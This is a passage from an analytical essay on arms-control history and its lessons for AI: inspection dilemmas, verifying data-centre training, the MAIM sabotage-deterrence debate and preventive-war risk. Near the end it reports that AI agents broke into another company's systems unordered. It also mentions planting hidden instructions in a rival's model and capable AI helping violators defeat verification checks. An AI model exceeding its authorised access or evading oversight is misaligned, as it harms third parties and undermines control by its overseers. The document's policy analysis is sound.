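A ban on possessing chemical weapons took much longer. Formal negotiations began in 1980, and the Soviet Union accepted compulsory inspections in 1987. Vaynman and Volpe explain that governments worried about exposing other military work and trade secrets, so the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 let inspected sites cover sensitive equipment and lock away documents. Chemical companies, already used to safety inspections at home, helped write the procedures. The United States destroyed the last of the world's declared stockpiles in 2023. But the convention has not stopped all use of chemical weapons. Syria joined in 2013 and kept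 using gas against its own people.

### Biological weapons

President Richard Nixon ended the United States' large biological weapons programme in November 1969. Field trials had shown that a cloud of germs could infect animals over a wide area, but American commanders already had nuclear weapons and saw little use for a weapon that took days to work and depended on the wind. Nixon's advisers also feared that poorer countries would learn from American research how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction.

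Nixon gave up biological weapons without waiting for an agreement. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 then banned developing or possessing them, but included no inspections. According to Vaynman and Volpe, its drafters left inspections out because the Soviet Union would have found them unacceptably intrusive. American officials also assumed that Soviet leaders would have little reason to cheat, since the United States had found the weapons of so little use.

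Leading Soviet biologists, however, persuaded their government that genetic engineering could produce much better biological weapons. They did so around 1973, when American scientists developed a practical way to move genes between organisms. The Soviet Union secretly built a programme that employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in institutes that supposedly worked on medicines and vaccines. After anthrax leaked at Sverdlovsk in 1979, officials blamed the outbreak on contaminated meat. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme existed.

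The convention's members later tried to add inspections, but the United States rejected a draft in 2001. Biotechnology companies had strongly opposed it, because inspectors might have learned about products still in development. The United States and the Soviet Union had judged biological weapons in 1972, when the underlying science was about to change. Without inspections, the United States had little chance of noticing that the Soviet Union had changed its mind.

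### Missile defence

By the late 1960s American and Soviet engineers knew that an attacker could overwhelm missile defences with extra warheads or fool them with decoys, usually for less than the defences cost. Both governments started building defences anyway. In 1967 Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, told the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that defences would push each side to build more missiles. Kosygin answered that defence was moral and attack was not.

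Soviet leaders later agreed to limits, and the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty restricted each country to two sites with 100 interceptors apiece. A 1974 amendment cut this to one site. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that Nixon's government combined the aims of disarmament, stability and advantage. People who wanted fewer weapons could support the treaty, and so could those who thought neither side would dare to strike first without defences against retaliation. It also suited officials who wanted an advantage over the Soviet Union, because Congress was reluctant to pay for an American system and the treaty would limit the Soviet one.

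Each country used satellites and other intelligence to check whether the other was complying. In the 1980s the United States found a large radar at Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, that broke the rules. The Soviet Union admitted the violation in 1989 and demolished the radar.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty ended because the United States no longer wanted it. In December 2001 President George W. Bush gave the required six months' notice, arguing that the country had to defend itself against states such as North Korea and Iran. The Soviet Union no longer existed, and Russia was then too weak to retaliate strongly. In 2018 President Vladimir Putin presented several new Russian nuclear weapons as a response to the American withdrawal.

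### The risk of letting inspectors in

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that states seldom let inspectors go anywhere at any time, even though this could reassure a worried rival, because inspectors would learn too much. Someone who checks a base for banned missiles also learns how to attack the base. An inspection thorough enough to prove that a state is keeping an agreement may therefore make that state more vulnerable to attack.

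In their model, one state suspects that a rival might arm in secret. An agreement can work only if cheating is likely enough to be detected that the rival won't try it, and if inspections don't reveal so much about the rival that the suspicious state would rather attack than keep the agreement.

In an invented example, two states share a prize worth 1 a year, or 10 in total at the earlier discount rate of 0.9. Without an agreement, the suspicious state attacks. The war is worth 5.5 to that state and 1.5 to its rival, and it destroys the remaining 3. The rival can spend 0.1 a year trying to develop a new weapon, with a 30 percent chance of success each year. Once the rival had the weapon, a war would be worth 7 to it. The table applies Coe and Vaynman's formulas to three kinds of inspection.

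| What inspectors learn besides compliance | Value of attacking, to the suspicious state | Yearly chance of detection needed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing useful | 5.5 | 30% |
| Some military secrets, which also cut the rival's value of war to 1 | 6.5 | 54% |
| Enough to make an attack much easier | 7 | No agreement is possible |

If spies and satellites can catch cheating 30 percent of the time, the two states don't need inspectors. Otherwise, inspections help only if they reveal little beyond whether a state is cheating. As attacking becomes more attractive, the suspicious state will give up less to reward its rival for complying, so the agreement depends more on detecting cheating. Eventually attacking becomes so attractive that the agreement fails even with perfect detection.

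In 1922 the naval powers agreed to limit their battleships. They didn't need inspections, because a battleship took years to build and spies could easily see it in the dockyard. The same governments failed to limit air forces. A factory that made airliners could switch to bombers, so an agreement would have required inspectors. Britain feared that inspectors would discover how few military supplies it had, and that France might then doubt its promise to defend France.

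In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere" to verify a ban on medium-range nuclear missiles, then realised it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its own secret factories. Negotiators later settled on much narrower access. At one Soviet factory, the Americans could use a sensor that detected banned missiles without revealing the design of permitted ones. Mikhail Gorbachev's government also concluded that its generals were resisting inspections largely to hide waste and incompetence. The two countries signed the treaty in 1987. A change of leaders may help in other cases too. In a 2026 book introduced by New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman argues that political upheaval inside a country can make arms control possible.

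Coe and Vaynman also explain why Saddam Hussein obstructed inspectors after he had ended his weapons programmes. The inspectors wanted to see his palaces and question the office that ran his personal security. The Central Intelligence Agency had placed people in earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to contact Iraqis planning a coup. American officials took his resistance as evidence that he was hiding weapons. Coe and Vaynman conclude that the United States would not have invaded in 2003 if inspections had been safe for Saddam. That may go too far, since some American officials wanted to remove him anyway, but safe inspections would have taken away their main public argument for war.

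### When a weapon looks like an ordinary product

How much inspectors need to see depends partly on the technology. Vaynman and Volpe focus on how easily an outsider can tell its military uses from its civilian ones, and how widely armed forces and businesses use it. If the military version is hard to recognise, inspectors have to look closely. If the technology is everywhere, a close look reveals secrets unrelated to the agreement. Vaynman and Volpe call the combination of these two conditions a "dead zone" for arms control.

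| | Technology has few uses | Technology is in use almost everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| Military version is easy to recognise | Long-range missiles since about 1970: satellites could count them | Warships: the 1922 treaty relied on spies and public information |
| Military version is hard to recognise | Nuclear material: inspectors visit the plants | Satellites since about 1970: attempts to ban anti-satellite weapons failed |

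A technology can move from one category to another. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree to freeze their missile forces, partly because space rockets and missiles used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s missiles stood in underground silos, while space rockets still took off from large open pads, and the two countries agreed to limit missiles without inspections. Coe and Vaynman attribute the agreement to better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe attribute it to missiles and space rockets becoming easier to tell apart, since sharper photographs would not help if the two looked the same.

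Peaceful and military uses of space technology became harder to tell apart over time. The first satellites did only a few jobs, but by the late 1970s a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it. Soviet negotiators wanted a ban on anti-satellite weapons to cover the American Space Shuttle. The Americans insisted that the shuttle was not a weapon but could not find a safe way to prove it.

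Mistaking a civilian site for a military one can also lead to an attack. In August 1998 the United States fired cruise missiles at the al-Shifa factory in Sudan, which it suspected of making an ingredient of nerve gas. The factory made medicines, and the main evidence against it was a disputed soil sample.

Vaynman and Volpe tested their theory on 24 weapon technologies, counting some more than once because they had changed over time. Five were in the dead zone: cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology and modern space technology. The only real agreement among them was the Biological Weapons Convention, which the Soviet Union broke on a huge scale. This fits the theory, but five cases are few, and the researchers classified the technologies themselves. The theory allows either outcome for chemical and biological weapons because both have few military uses and many civilian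 ones, so Vaynman and Volpe chose between the predictions by studying which concern had mattered more in the negotiations.

### Is AI in the dead zone?

In their essay in Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe reject proposals for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency because military and civilian AI are so hard to tell apart and inspections would expose so many other secrets. By contrast, the existing agency's inspectors can visit a nuclear power station and learn almost nothing about the country's tanks or aircraft.

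They also expect AI to make other weapons harder to recognise. Heavy guns and armour distinguish a warship from a cargo ship, but a self-steering cargo ship could carry missile launchers and still look like any other. A software change could let an army use farmers' drones for scouting.

Vaynman and Volpe consider limits on AI itself hopeless, so they propose that governments keep military AI visibly separate from civilian AI. A "cartel" of leading states and companies would set the rules. Members might put a digital watermark in every military system, run it on special chips and isolated networks, and build it so that auditors could follow its reasoning. Countries outside the cartel would have to accept the rules to buy advanced military AI. Vaynman and Volpe base the idea on the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members restrict exports to countries without nuclear safeguards.

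Companies might join for commercial reasons. Armed forces are rich customers and could choose to buy only from members. American chemical firms supported the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because staying outside it could have cost them $600 million a year. Governments can also provide services that firms can't, such as the customs checks that support the Kimberley Process, a scheme to keep diamonds that finance wars off the market.

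The proposal has a serious weakness because a watermark identifies only systems that their owners have chosen to mark. A cheat would leave it out, and inspectors would again need to examine civilian AI. The cartel also wouldn't limit how powerful AI became. Vaynman and Volpe accept that it could work only if no state expected a sudden, overwhelming advantage from AGI or from cheating, but the governments that most fear superintelligence expect such an advantage.

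### Can anyone check what a data centre is doing?

Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, is more hopeful about detecting the training of leading AI systems. This training takes thousands of advanced chips in large buildings that need a lot of power and cooling, so it is harder to hide, more like a missile silo than a germ laboratory. Daley considers an agreement in which the United States and China would announce any training run above a certain amount of computing and let monitors check it. Neither would have to stop training, but each would get warning of the other's large runs, which could be worth having if neither expected a temporary lead to become permanent.

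Getting that warning would also risk exposing secrets, as Coe and Vaynman's theory predicts. Records of how a country uses its chips could reveal how quickly it can gather computing power in an emergency and which sites do secret work. Daley points out that better analysis increases this risk, because software that finds forbidden training in the records can also find other secrets there. He therefore wants systems that collect only the evidence needed and let the inspected country confirm that they collect nothing more. Nobody has shown that such a system would withstand a determined government.

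Several recent studies work on parts of this problem:

- **Finding the computers.** *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends tracking AI chips, because a search for secret data centres would probably miss some.
- **Finding undeclared work.** *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to prove that a group of computers ran nothing its owner had not declared, using records of the data going in and out. Someone would still have to decide whether the declared work was allowed.
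- **Recognising hidden training.** *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses the electric current that a chip draws to check what it is doing. The test data, from an Nvidia H200 chip, included training hidden among the ordinary work of answering users.
- **Proving which model ran.** *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) cuts the time for a mathematical proof from minutes to milliseconds. The method covers a finished model's answers and does not cover training.

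Training is harder to verify. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) looks at chips that can certify what they have run while keeping the data secret. As of April 2026, this worked on single chips, but the largest training runs use hundreds or thousands together. The research as a whole suggests that monitors may soon be able to check a known site if its owner cooperates, but that they are much further from proving that a country has no hidden site, which is what a worried rival most wants to know.

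Computing power is also an imperfect measure of what an AI system can do. Better algorithms get more out of the same chips, so a permitted training run might eventually produce a system the agreement was meant to restrict. Some models also become more capable without new training when they spend longer on each answer. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that highly capable AI could help violators defeat the checks.

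Governments would still have to decide how much doubt about compliance to accept. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. As Daley explains, neither number was based on the science. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, which were the hardest to tell from earthquakes. An international group of scientists later spent two decades developing and testing a better monitoring system, and a treaty banning all tests followed in 1996. The system detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017. But the treaty has never come into force, because the United States, China and several other countries have not ratified it.

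## Could threats of sabotage stop a race to superintelligence?

A government that can't verify an agreement on AI could threaten to sabotage a rival's project. In March 2025, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* that such threats might keep any one country from using AI to dominate the others. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation. Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then running Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI companies. They called the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War stand-off in which each superpower could destroy the other even after being attacked.

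### Why rivals might turn to sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues expect governments to fear a rival's superintelligence whether or not the rival can control it. A rival that can control it may develop new weapons faster than anyone can respond, and perhaps find a way to disarm nuclear powers. If the rival can't control it, the AI may endanger every country, including the one that built it. Promises of restraint would not help much, because of the commitment problem. For example, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to the proposal's critics, argues that an American promise to use superintelligence peacefully would not reassure Russia.

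They most fear an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems take over all the work of designing better AI systems. Thousands of AI systems doing research around the clock could turn a lead of a few months into one that nobody could close. People would also have little time to notice if something was going wrong.

A worried government would probably start by spying on the project. Next it might blackmail an employee into tampering with the training data, or have hackers degrade a training run so subtly that the finished system just seemed disappointing. If that failed, it could openly attack the computers that control a data centre's cooling or power supply. After that, it could launch missile strikes on data centres, which Hendrycks and colleagues think would probably be unnecessary, and threaten targets unrelated to AI.

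They think such attacks are already possible. The largest data centres are too big and too hot to bury easily, laboratories guard their secrets poorly, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. MAIM is therefore partly a prediction that governments will behave this way and partly advice on how to make that behaviour less dangerous.

The advice to governments is to develop better cyberattacks, so that nobody has to use missiles, and to settle in advance which projects are unacceptable and how they would respond to each. They should also build data centres far from cities, avoid fortifying them in ways that would alarm a rival, and let each other check what the computers are doing. A country that followed this advice would deliberately leave its most valuable research open to attack, much as the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty left American and Soviet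 cities open to missiles.

### A threat to prevent, not to retaliate

Under MAD, a country threatens to retaliate if attacked, whereas under MAIM it threatens to stop a rival's project before it succeeds. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They call such attacks pre-emptive, though most would be preventive.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a formula to show why the threat of nuclear retaliation works. Suppose a first strike has a probability π of destroying the enemy's arsenal. If it succeeds, the attacker wins a prize, and if it fails, the attacker suffers destruction worth D. The attacker also loses I in either case. Striking is better than waiting only if the prize is worth more than (I + (1 − π)D)/π. If D is 1,000 and I is 10, the prize must be worth more than 1,020 when the strike has an even chance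 of success, and more than 9,100 when the chance is one in ten. Missile submarines keep π close to zero, so hardly any prize is large enough to justify a strike, and both sides can safely wait.

In the paper's model of a race to AGI, waiting is dangerous. The winner dominates the loser too completely for the loser to retaliate, and if the winner's AI goes wrong, the loser suffers too. MAIM is meant to solve this problem by having the losing side act before the race is over, but both sides must then stay ready to attack first. Mazarr therefore argues that MAIM reverses the logic of MAD, since the Cold War superpowers avoided direct war partly because neither could gain from a first strike.

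Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, list other differences. Governments can recognise a nuclear attack, see it coming and tell who launched it, and a bomb can't decide to launch itself. Governments may have none of these advantages with AI. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that critics are judging MAIM by the standards of retaliation, and that a government can conclude its next project might also fail without knowing who attacked it. They add that MAD has survived even though reality never fully matched its assumptions, and that MAIM only has to last until governments can build something easier to verify.

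That seems fair, but MAIM still has to meet the ordinary requirements of deterrence. *Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists seven. Three concern the line that a rival must not cross: everyone must know where the line is, the rival must be unable to reach its goal without crossing it, and others must be able to see when the rival crosses it. The state making the threat must also be able and willing to carry it out. The threatened loss must outweigh what the rival hopes to gain, and the rival must weigh the two when deciding what to do.

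### Could a government see what its rival was doing?

Arnold (2025) warns in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* that American analysts could make two opposite mistakes. They might see China stockpiling advanced chips for an ordinary cloud computing service and conclude that it was close to superintelligence. Or they might miss a new kind of model that let a Chinese laboratory leap ahead with chips the analysts already knew about.

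Counting chips and data centres would not prevent such surprises. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that cost far less to develop than leading American ones and surprised senior officials of both the Biden and Trump administrations. Spies would also have to follow many laboratories, some with several sites. Arnold thinks this would be easier for China than for the United States, because American laboratories have weak security and Chinese ones work closely with an authoritarian government. Spying can also make the race worse, since a state that steals files to learn how far a rival has got may be able to use them to catch up.

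Hendrycks and Khoja accept much of this but blame the race itself. Governments will spy on each other's AI projects whatever anyone writes about deterrence, and poor information may drive them to attack too early. The threat of sabotage at least gives them a reason to accept inspections sooner than they otherwise would.

They are probably right about where the fear comes from. But inspections good enough to reassure a frightened rival do not exist yet, while cyberattacks are improving quickly. In Debs and Monteiro's model of preventive war, improving the means of attack without improving intelligence makes a larger share of attacks mistaken. A government that followed the advice on cyberattacks but not on inspections could therefore make matters worse.

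### Where is the line?

Hendrycks and Khoja would set the threshold for sabotage at recursion, when a huge fleet of AI systems is designing the next generation without human direction. Abecassis objects that this is nearly the latest point at which a government could act. If recursion took only days or weeks to produce superintelligence, a rival would have no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most forecasts it takes months to years.

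Even a slow recursion may have no obvious beginning. A laboratory might let AI write some of its code, then most of it, then choose which experiments to run. No single step would look like a reason to attack. Abecassis calls this "salami slicing", taking something one thin slice at a time, as do Wildeford and Delaney. By October 2026, Rendall and colleagues thought the early stages had arguably begun, because AI coding agents had become so important to AI engineering. A government that had drawn its line at AI doing AI research would now have to decide whether its rivals had crossed it.

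A government also can't easily forbid only the dangerous part of AI development. A model that gets better at programming usually gets better at AI research too, and even its developers can't predict exactly what it will be able to do. Developers can also improve a model after its main training, by training it further or giving it better tools.

Hendrycks and colleagues suggest using the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. Abecassis finds this circular, because a government can't credibly threaten to punish something it can't see, and it would need the inspections to see it. The government could instead threaten a rival's ordinary AI services or power grid, but that would be a far more aggressive policy.

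Deterrence does not always need an exact threshold. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on vital infrastructure with nuclear weapons. They have not said how destructive it would have to be, and Hendrycks and Khoja point out that no rival seems eager to test that threshold. If governments misunderstood each other about AI, a small early attack could show a rival that its AI development had gone too far.

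The comparison is weaker than it looks because countries don't routinely take down foreign power grids, so even a vague threat against doing so refers to a recognisable act. By contrast, laboratories improve their AI every week, so a vague threat doesn't make clear which improvements would provoke sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja also say that MAIM works even if nobody can tell who carried out the sabotage. But sabotage can't warn a rival that mistakes it for a software bug, so a government would have to choose between hiding its attack and using it as a warning.

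Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or at the number of them in one place. These are easier to monitor, and the world would still be a long way from superintelligence when a country crossed the line. But everyone would have to give up or postpone some of the benefits of AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, proposed something similar in a 2023 magazine article, calling for a moratorium whose members would be willing to bomb a data centre that broke it.

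### How much time would sabotage buy?

Engineers watch large training runs closely, so they would probably notice sabotage. They also save copies of the model during training and can restart from an earlier one. A program that destroyed chips would have to spread across many kinds of machine before somebody turned off the power. Abecassis therefore expects sabotage to delay a project without stopping it, and notes that even Stuxnet reached only a small share of Iran's centrifuges. In the war games he describes, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other in secret, and both kept going at a slower pace.

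The case for MAIM is stronger for attacks on hardware than for attacks on software. A country can restore a damaged model from a copy, but it can't quickly replace tens of thousands of chips if an attacker also cuts off the supply. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney suggests that a state could also plant hidden instructions in a rival's AI, or merely claim to have done so. The rival might then be afraid to trust the system with weapons. Delaney counts sabotage as a success if it delays a project by at least six months, and estimates about a 25 percent chance that threats or attacks would cause such a delay.

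Whether a six-month delay matters depends on how far ahead the project is. Suppose the leading country needs 12 more months to build superintelligence, and its rival sabotages the project and delays it by six months. The table shows what happens if the leader starts three months ahead or two years ahead, and what happens if it then delays its rival by six months in return.

| | Three-month lead | Two-year lead |
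|---|---|---|
| No sabotage | Leader finishes in month 12, rival in month 15 | Leader finishes in month 12, rival in month 36 |
| Rival sabotages leader | Rival finishes in month 15, leader in month 18 | Leader finishes in month 18, rival in month 36 |
| Leader then does the same to rival | Leader finishes in month 18, rival in month 21 | Leader finishes in month 18, rival in month 42 |

If each attack delays a project by six months, one attack is enough to overtake a country that is three months ahead. This makes sabotage tempting, but it also gives the former leader a strong reason to retaliate. If it does so successfully, it regains its three-month lead, both countries have lost six months, and they are presumably more hostile. One attack barely changes the race if the leader is two years ahead. The rival would need four equally successful attacks to draw level, and the leader would be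 on guard after the first.

The attack also gives safety researchers less extra time when the race is close. If a rival sets back a leader with a three-month lead by six months and then races on, superintelligence arrives only three months later than it would have. The delay lasts the full six months only if the rival also stops, or if the leader makes it stop.

These dates may understate the importance of a short lead. If AI systems did research ten times as fast as people, they would make as much progress in three months as people make in two and a half years. A country three months behind might then be in as much danger as one that is years behind today. A commenter defending MAIM under Wildeford and Delaney's article therefore counts stealing a rival's model as a kind of sabotage, even though theft narrows the gap without slowing the leader.

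### Would anyone believe the threat?

A threat to destroy a project may not persuade a country to give it up. The RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr made this objection in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). Abandoning the project means losing it for certain, while a country that carries on loses it only if the sabotage works.

In an invented example, a government values superintelligence at 100, and its project costs 10. If sabotage works 80 percent of the time, the project's expected value is still 20 − 10 = 10, so the government goes ahead. To deter it, sabotage would have to work more than 90 percent of the time. If a failed project also brings a punishment that the government counts as a loss of 50, such as an attack on the country's power grid, sabotage has to work only a little more than 60 percent of the time. Abecassis fears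 that MAIM would begin as deterrence by denial but come to depend on punishment, which is more likely to cause a war.

Hendrycks and Khoja think the threat of sabotage can be useful even if it doesn't stop a project. A country that expected sabotage would have to spend money and time protecting itself, which would slow its research. It might choose safer methods if the threat applied only to recursion. And if it fortified its data centres and refused to talk, its rivals would learn that it was determined to win and could plan accordingly. This might be a mixed benefit, because the next step could be war.

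A threat of sabotage is hardest to believe when the target has nuclear weapons. According to Mazarr, neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets on the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney point out that even a cyberattack could be dangerous, because the American nuclear policy of 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging one. Hendrycks and Khoja cite this kind of threat as evidence that deterrence can work without a precise threshold. But a threat that deters China from attacking the American power grid might also deter it from attacking an American data centre.

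The methods that would delay a rival the most are also the ones a government would be least likely to use. Delaney lists options for China that include cyberattacks, hiring criminals to cut cables, missile strikes, and a nuclear explosion high above the United States. The explosion would damage electronics across much of the country and could set AI back by years, but it would also be a nuclear attack on a country with thousands of warheads. Cyberattacks are a far more believable threat, partly because governments already carry them out, but they may delay a rival by only a few months.

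Most people today consider it normal to train an AI model and outrageous to bomb a data centre, but those attitudes could change. Rehman and colleagues call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive", while Hendrycks and Khoja say that the phrase better describes a bid for total dominance, and that stopping such a bid would be self-defence. They note that MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930. However, governments accepted it only after Hiroshima showed what an atomic bomb could do. A government that waited for similar proof of what superintelligence could do might be too late to stop it.

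### Could sabotage stay limited?

Rehman and colleagues fear what they call a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each government watches the other's laboratories with near paranoia. Arnold describes how this could lead to an attack even if neither side had crossed a red line. American leaders might think that China was about to sabotage them because it believed they were close to superintelligence. They might then attack first, and Chinese leaders, knowing this, would have a reason to act even sooner.

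Hendrycks and Khoja answer by pointing to the sequence of steps from spying to strikes. If both governments know that a small intrusion comes well before a missile, the victim of the intrusion has time to negotiate. If data centres were remote, a government could also attack them without killing many people or damaging anything else. Without such understandings, they argue, governments would still have the same fears, and one might go straight to war. They think a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' best models.

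The steps would help only if both sides saw them the same way. An attacker might see disabling a cooling system as a mild warning, while the victim might find that the computers it cooled also served its hospitals, banks and army, and treat the attack as much more serious. Sabotage could also backfire, as Schram's "hassling" does, by encouraging the rival to take risks that end in war.

Under Hendrycks and colleagues' plan, any sabotage would also have to come before a country reached superintelligence. Mazarr notes that the country could probably block an attack after that, so a worried government would feel pressure to act early, when its evidence was weakest. He doubts that there will be one decisive moment, because he expects superintelligence to come gradually and unevenly. Like Frelinger and Mueller, he would rather make AI industries hard to destroy than keep them vulnerable.

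### Is it still safer than racing?

A risky form of deterrence could still be better than an uncontrolled race. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) cautiously argue for considering it. They begin with the argument for racing, which treats the choice as a prisoner's dilemma in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced.

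| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| A country that holds back gets | 3 | 0 |
| A country that races gets, according to advocates of racing | 4 | 2 |
| A country that races gets, according to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum | 3 | 1 |

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum assign lower payoffs to racing because it makes accidents and war more likely, and because the winner might not dominate the loser. Only the order of the payoffs matters. A country gains nothing by racing if its rival holds back, but it still does better to race if its rival races. Each country therefore needs to keep its rival from racing, and threatening sabotage is one way to do that. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum prefer cooperation because agreed inspections are less likely to lead to war.

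Proponents of deterrence by sabotage don't expect it to work for ever. Sabotage can hold back the largest projects, but researchers elsewhere would go on improving chips and algorithms until somebody could build the same system without a huge data centre. The pause would be valuable if people used it to make AI safer and to negotiate. The case for sabotage is stronger if a catastrophe seems close and nobody has another way to prevent it.

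Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also explain how deterrence could go wrong. If laboratories became very good at keeping out hackers and spies, missile strikes might be the only threat left. Someone in one of the governments might not understand the arrangement, or might wrongly believe that a particular data centre held a forbidden project. Rivals in a long stand-off would also want AI that was good at gaining power over an enemy, and that skill could be dangerous in a system that people may not be able to control.

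They conclude that they can't tell whether deterrence or racing is more likely to end in nuclear war. This is a modest defence of MAIM, and probably the strongest one available. It depends heavily on the state that threatens sabotage also showing restraint in its own AI development. A government that sabotages its rival while rushing ahead itself is still racing, and it gives its rival even more reason to hurry.

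### What changed in 2026?

When Hendrycks and colleagues published their proposal, computer attacks still depended mainly on skilled people. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) report in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that by March 2026 Anthropic had found that its Mythos model could hack at the level of a national government. Anthropic soon began Project Glasswing to try to prevent a security crisis. Bilge (2026) reports in *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* that in August OpenAI said it could no longer rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, its most dangerous rating, in one of its systems.

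These abilities make sabotage easier, so more countries could attempt it, but they also help the defender. As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum anticipated, a leading laboratory can use thousands of copies of its best model to find and repair weaknesses in its own network. A country that is behind in AI would have to break in with a weaker model, so its cyberattacks might be least reliable when it most wanted to use them, as its rival was pulling away. For now the balance is less clear, because finding a weakness is often quicker than repairing it on every machine.

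Automated attacks could also confuse the signals MAIM relies on. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, though nobody had ordered a strike on a competitor. If an American agent did the same to a Chinese laboratory during a crisis, Chinese officials might reasonably take it for the first step of a sabotage campaign. They would find an American denial hard to believe, especially if the United States had announced that it would use such methods.

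Progress has also become less dependent on single large training runs. Developers now get much of their improvement from further training after the first run and from letting a model work longer on each problem. Ruining one run would therefore achieve less than it would have in early 2025. Attacking chips and electricity, which every method needs, would be more effective. But the computers used to test research ideas may also serve customers, so an attack on them would disrupt ordinary businesses and be harder to present as a limited strike on a dangerous project.

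By December 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were only a few months behind the leading closed models. Nobody can sabotage a model that is already on thousands of computers around the world. If the best open model is three months behind, destroying every copy of the leader's model would set the leader's software back by about three months at most, since the leader could start again from the open one. Only the loss of chips or skilled people would set the leader back further.

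A small gap also weakens the motive for sabotage, because a government has less to fear from a rival that is only slightly ahead. Wildeford and Delaney made this point in 2025, when they put China about six months behind the United States and thought China could probably steal any model it could not build. But a country needs enough chips to make full use of a model, even one it has downloaded or stolen. If the leader began a recursion with ten times as many chips as its rival, it could pull away even if both started with the same software.

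## How likely is a preventive attack over advanced AI?

If sabotage failed or seemed too slow, a frightened government might consider an open attack. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper, Burdette and Demelash (2025) ask whether AGI could tempt a state to start a war. They consider what governments would do if rapid progress continued, leaving aside whether AGI is coming. After examining three scenarios, they conclude that war is unlikely, but they think a state is more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one.

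### What would make leaders attack?

Burdette and Demelash's framework has four variables: what kind of shift in power leaders expect, whether force could prevent it, what they would lose by using force, and whether they think conflict with the rival is bound to come anyway. The newsletter Import AI quotes these from another version of the study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. An attack is most likely when leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, and that these changes will come quickly and give the first country to develop AGI a long-lasting advantage.

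This list gives a Chinese leader little reason to bomb American data centres. Mueller points out in Kreps and colleagues that the American AI industry is so large that a few small raids could not cripple it, and that a bigger attack would risk nuclear retaliation. The leader would also be relying on a forecast that AGI was near, which could easily be wrong. An American attack on Chinese data centres would carry much the same nuclear risk.

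### Why might the leader be the attacker?

A government that already had AGI, by contrast, would know that the technology worked and would have a clear advantage to lose. It might also believe that its new weapons could stop a rival's project at little risk.

The earlier model of a declining state suggests another reason. In the table, two states each expect their chance of winning a war to fall by 30 percentage points. The prize is again worth 1 a year, and each state values next year's income at 0.9 of this year's.

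| | A state whose rival is about to get AGI | A state whose AGI monopoly is about to end |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning a war now | 50% | 80% |
| Chance of winning after the shift | 20% | 50% |
| Attacks if war costs less than | 4 | 7 |
| If war costs 3, attacks if the chance of a shift exceeds | 44% | 19% |

The state with the monopoly is more likely to win, so it would accept greater losses from a war and attack on weaker evidence. The odds are invented, but the result fits both of Burdette and Demelash's findings. The damage from nuclear retaliation would far outweigh seven years of the prize, so neither state would attack if it expected such retaliation.

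Desperation could still push the weaker side to attack. Mueller gives the example of Japan in 1941, which started a disastrous war because its leaders thought peace would be worse. He finds it plausible that Chinese leaders facing a decisive defeat in the AI race would feel similarly. A threat to destroy China's AI projects in return might not stop them. Mueller writes that a losing state might be happy to lose its own projects if its rival lost more valuable ones.

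The only close historical comparison is the American monopoly on the atomic bomb, which the United States let end without attacking the Soviet Union. But it could not have been confident of destroying the Soviet programme. A state with AGI might be more confident of destroying a rival's programme, whether or not that confidence was justified.

### Would losing the race be a disaster?

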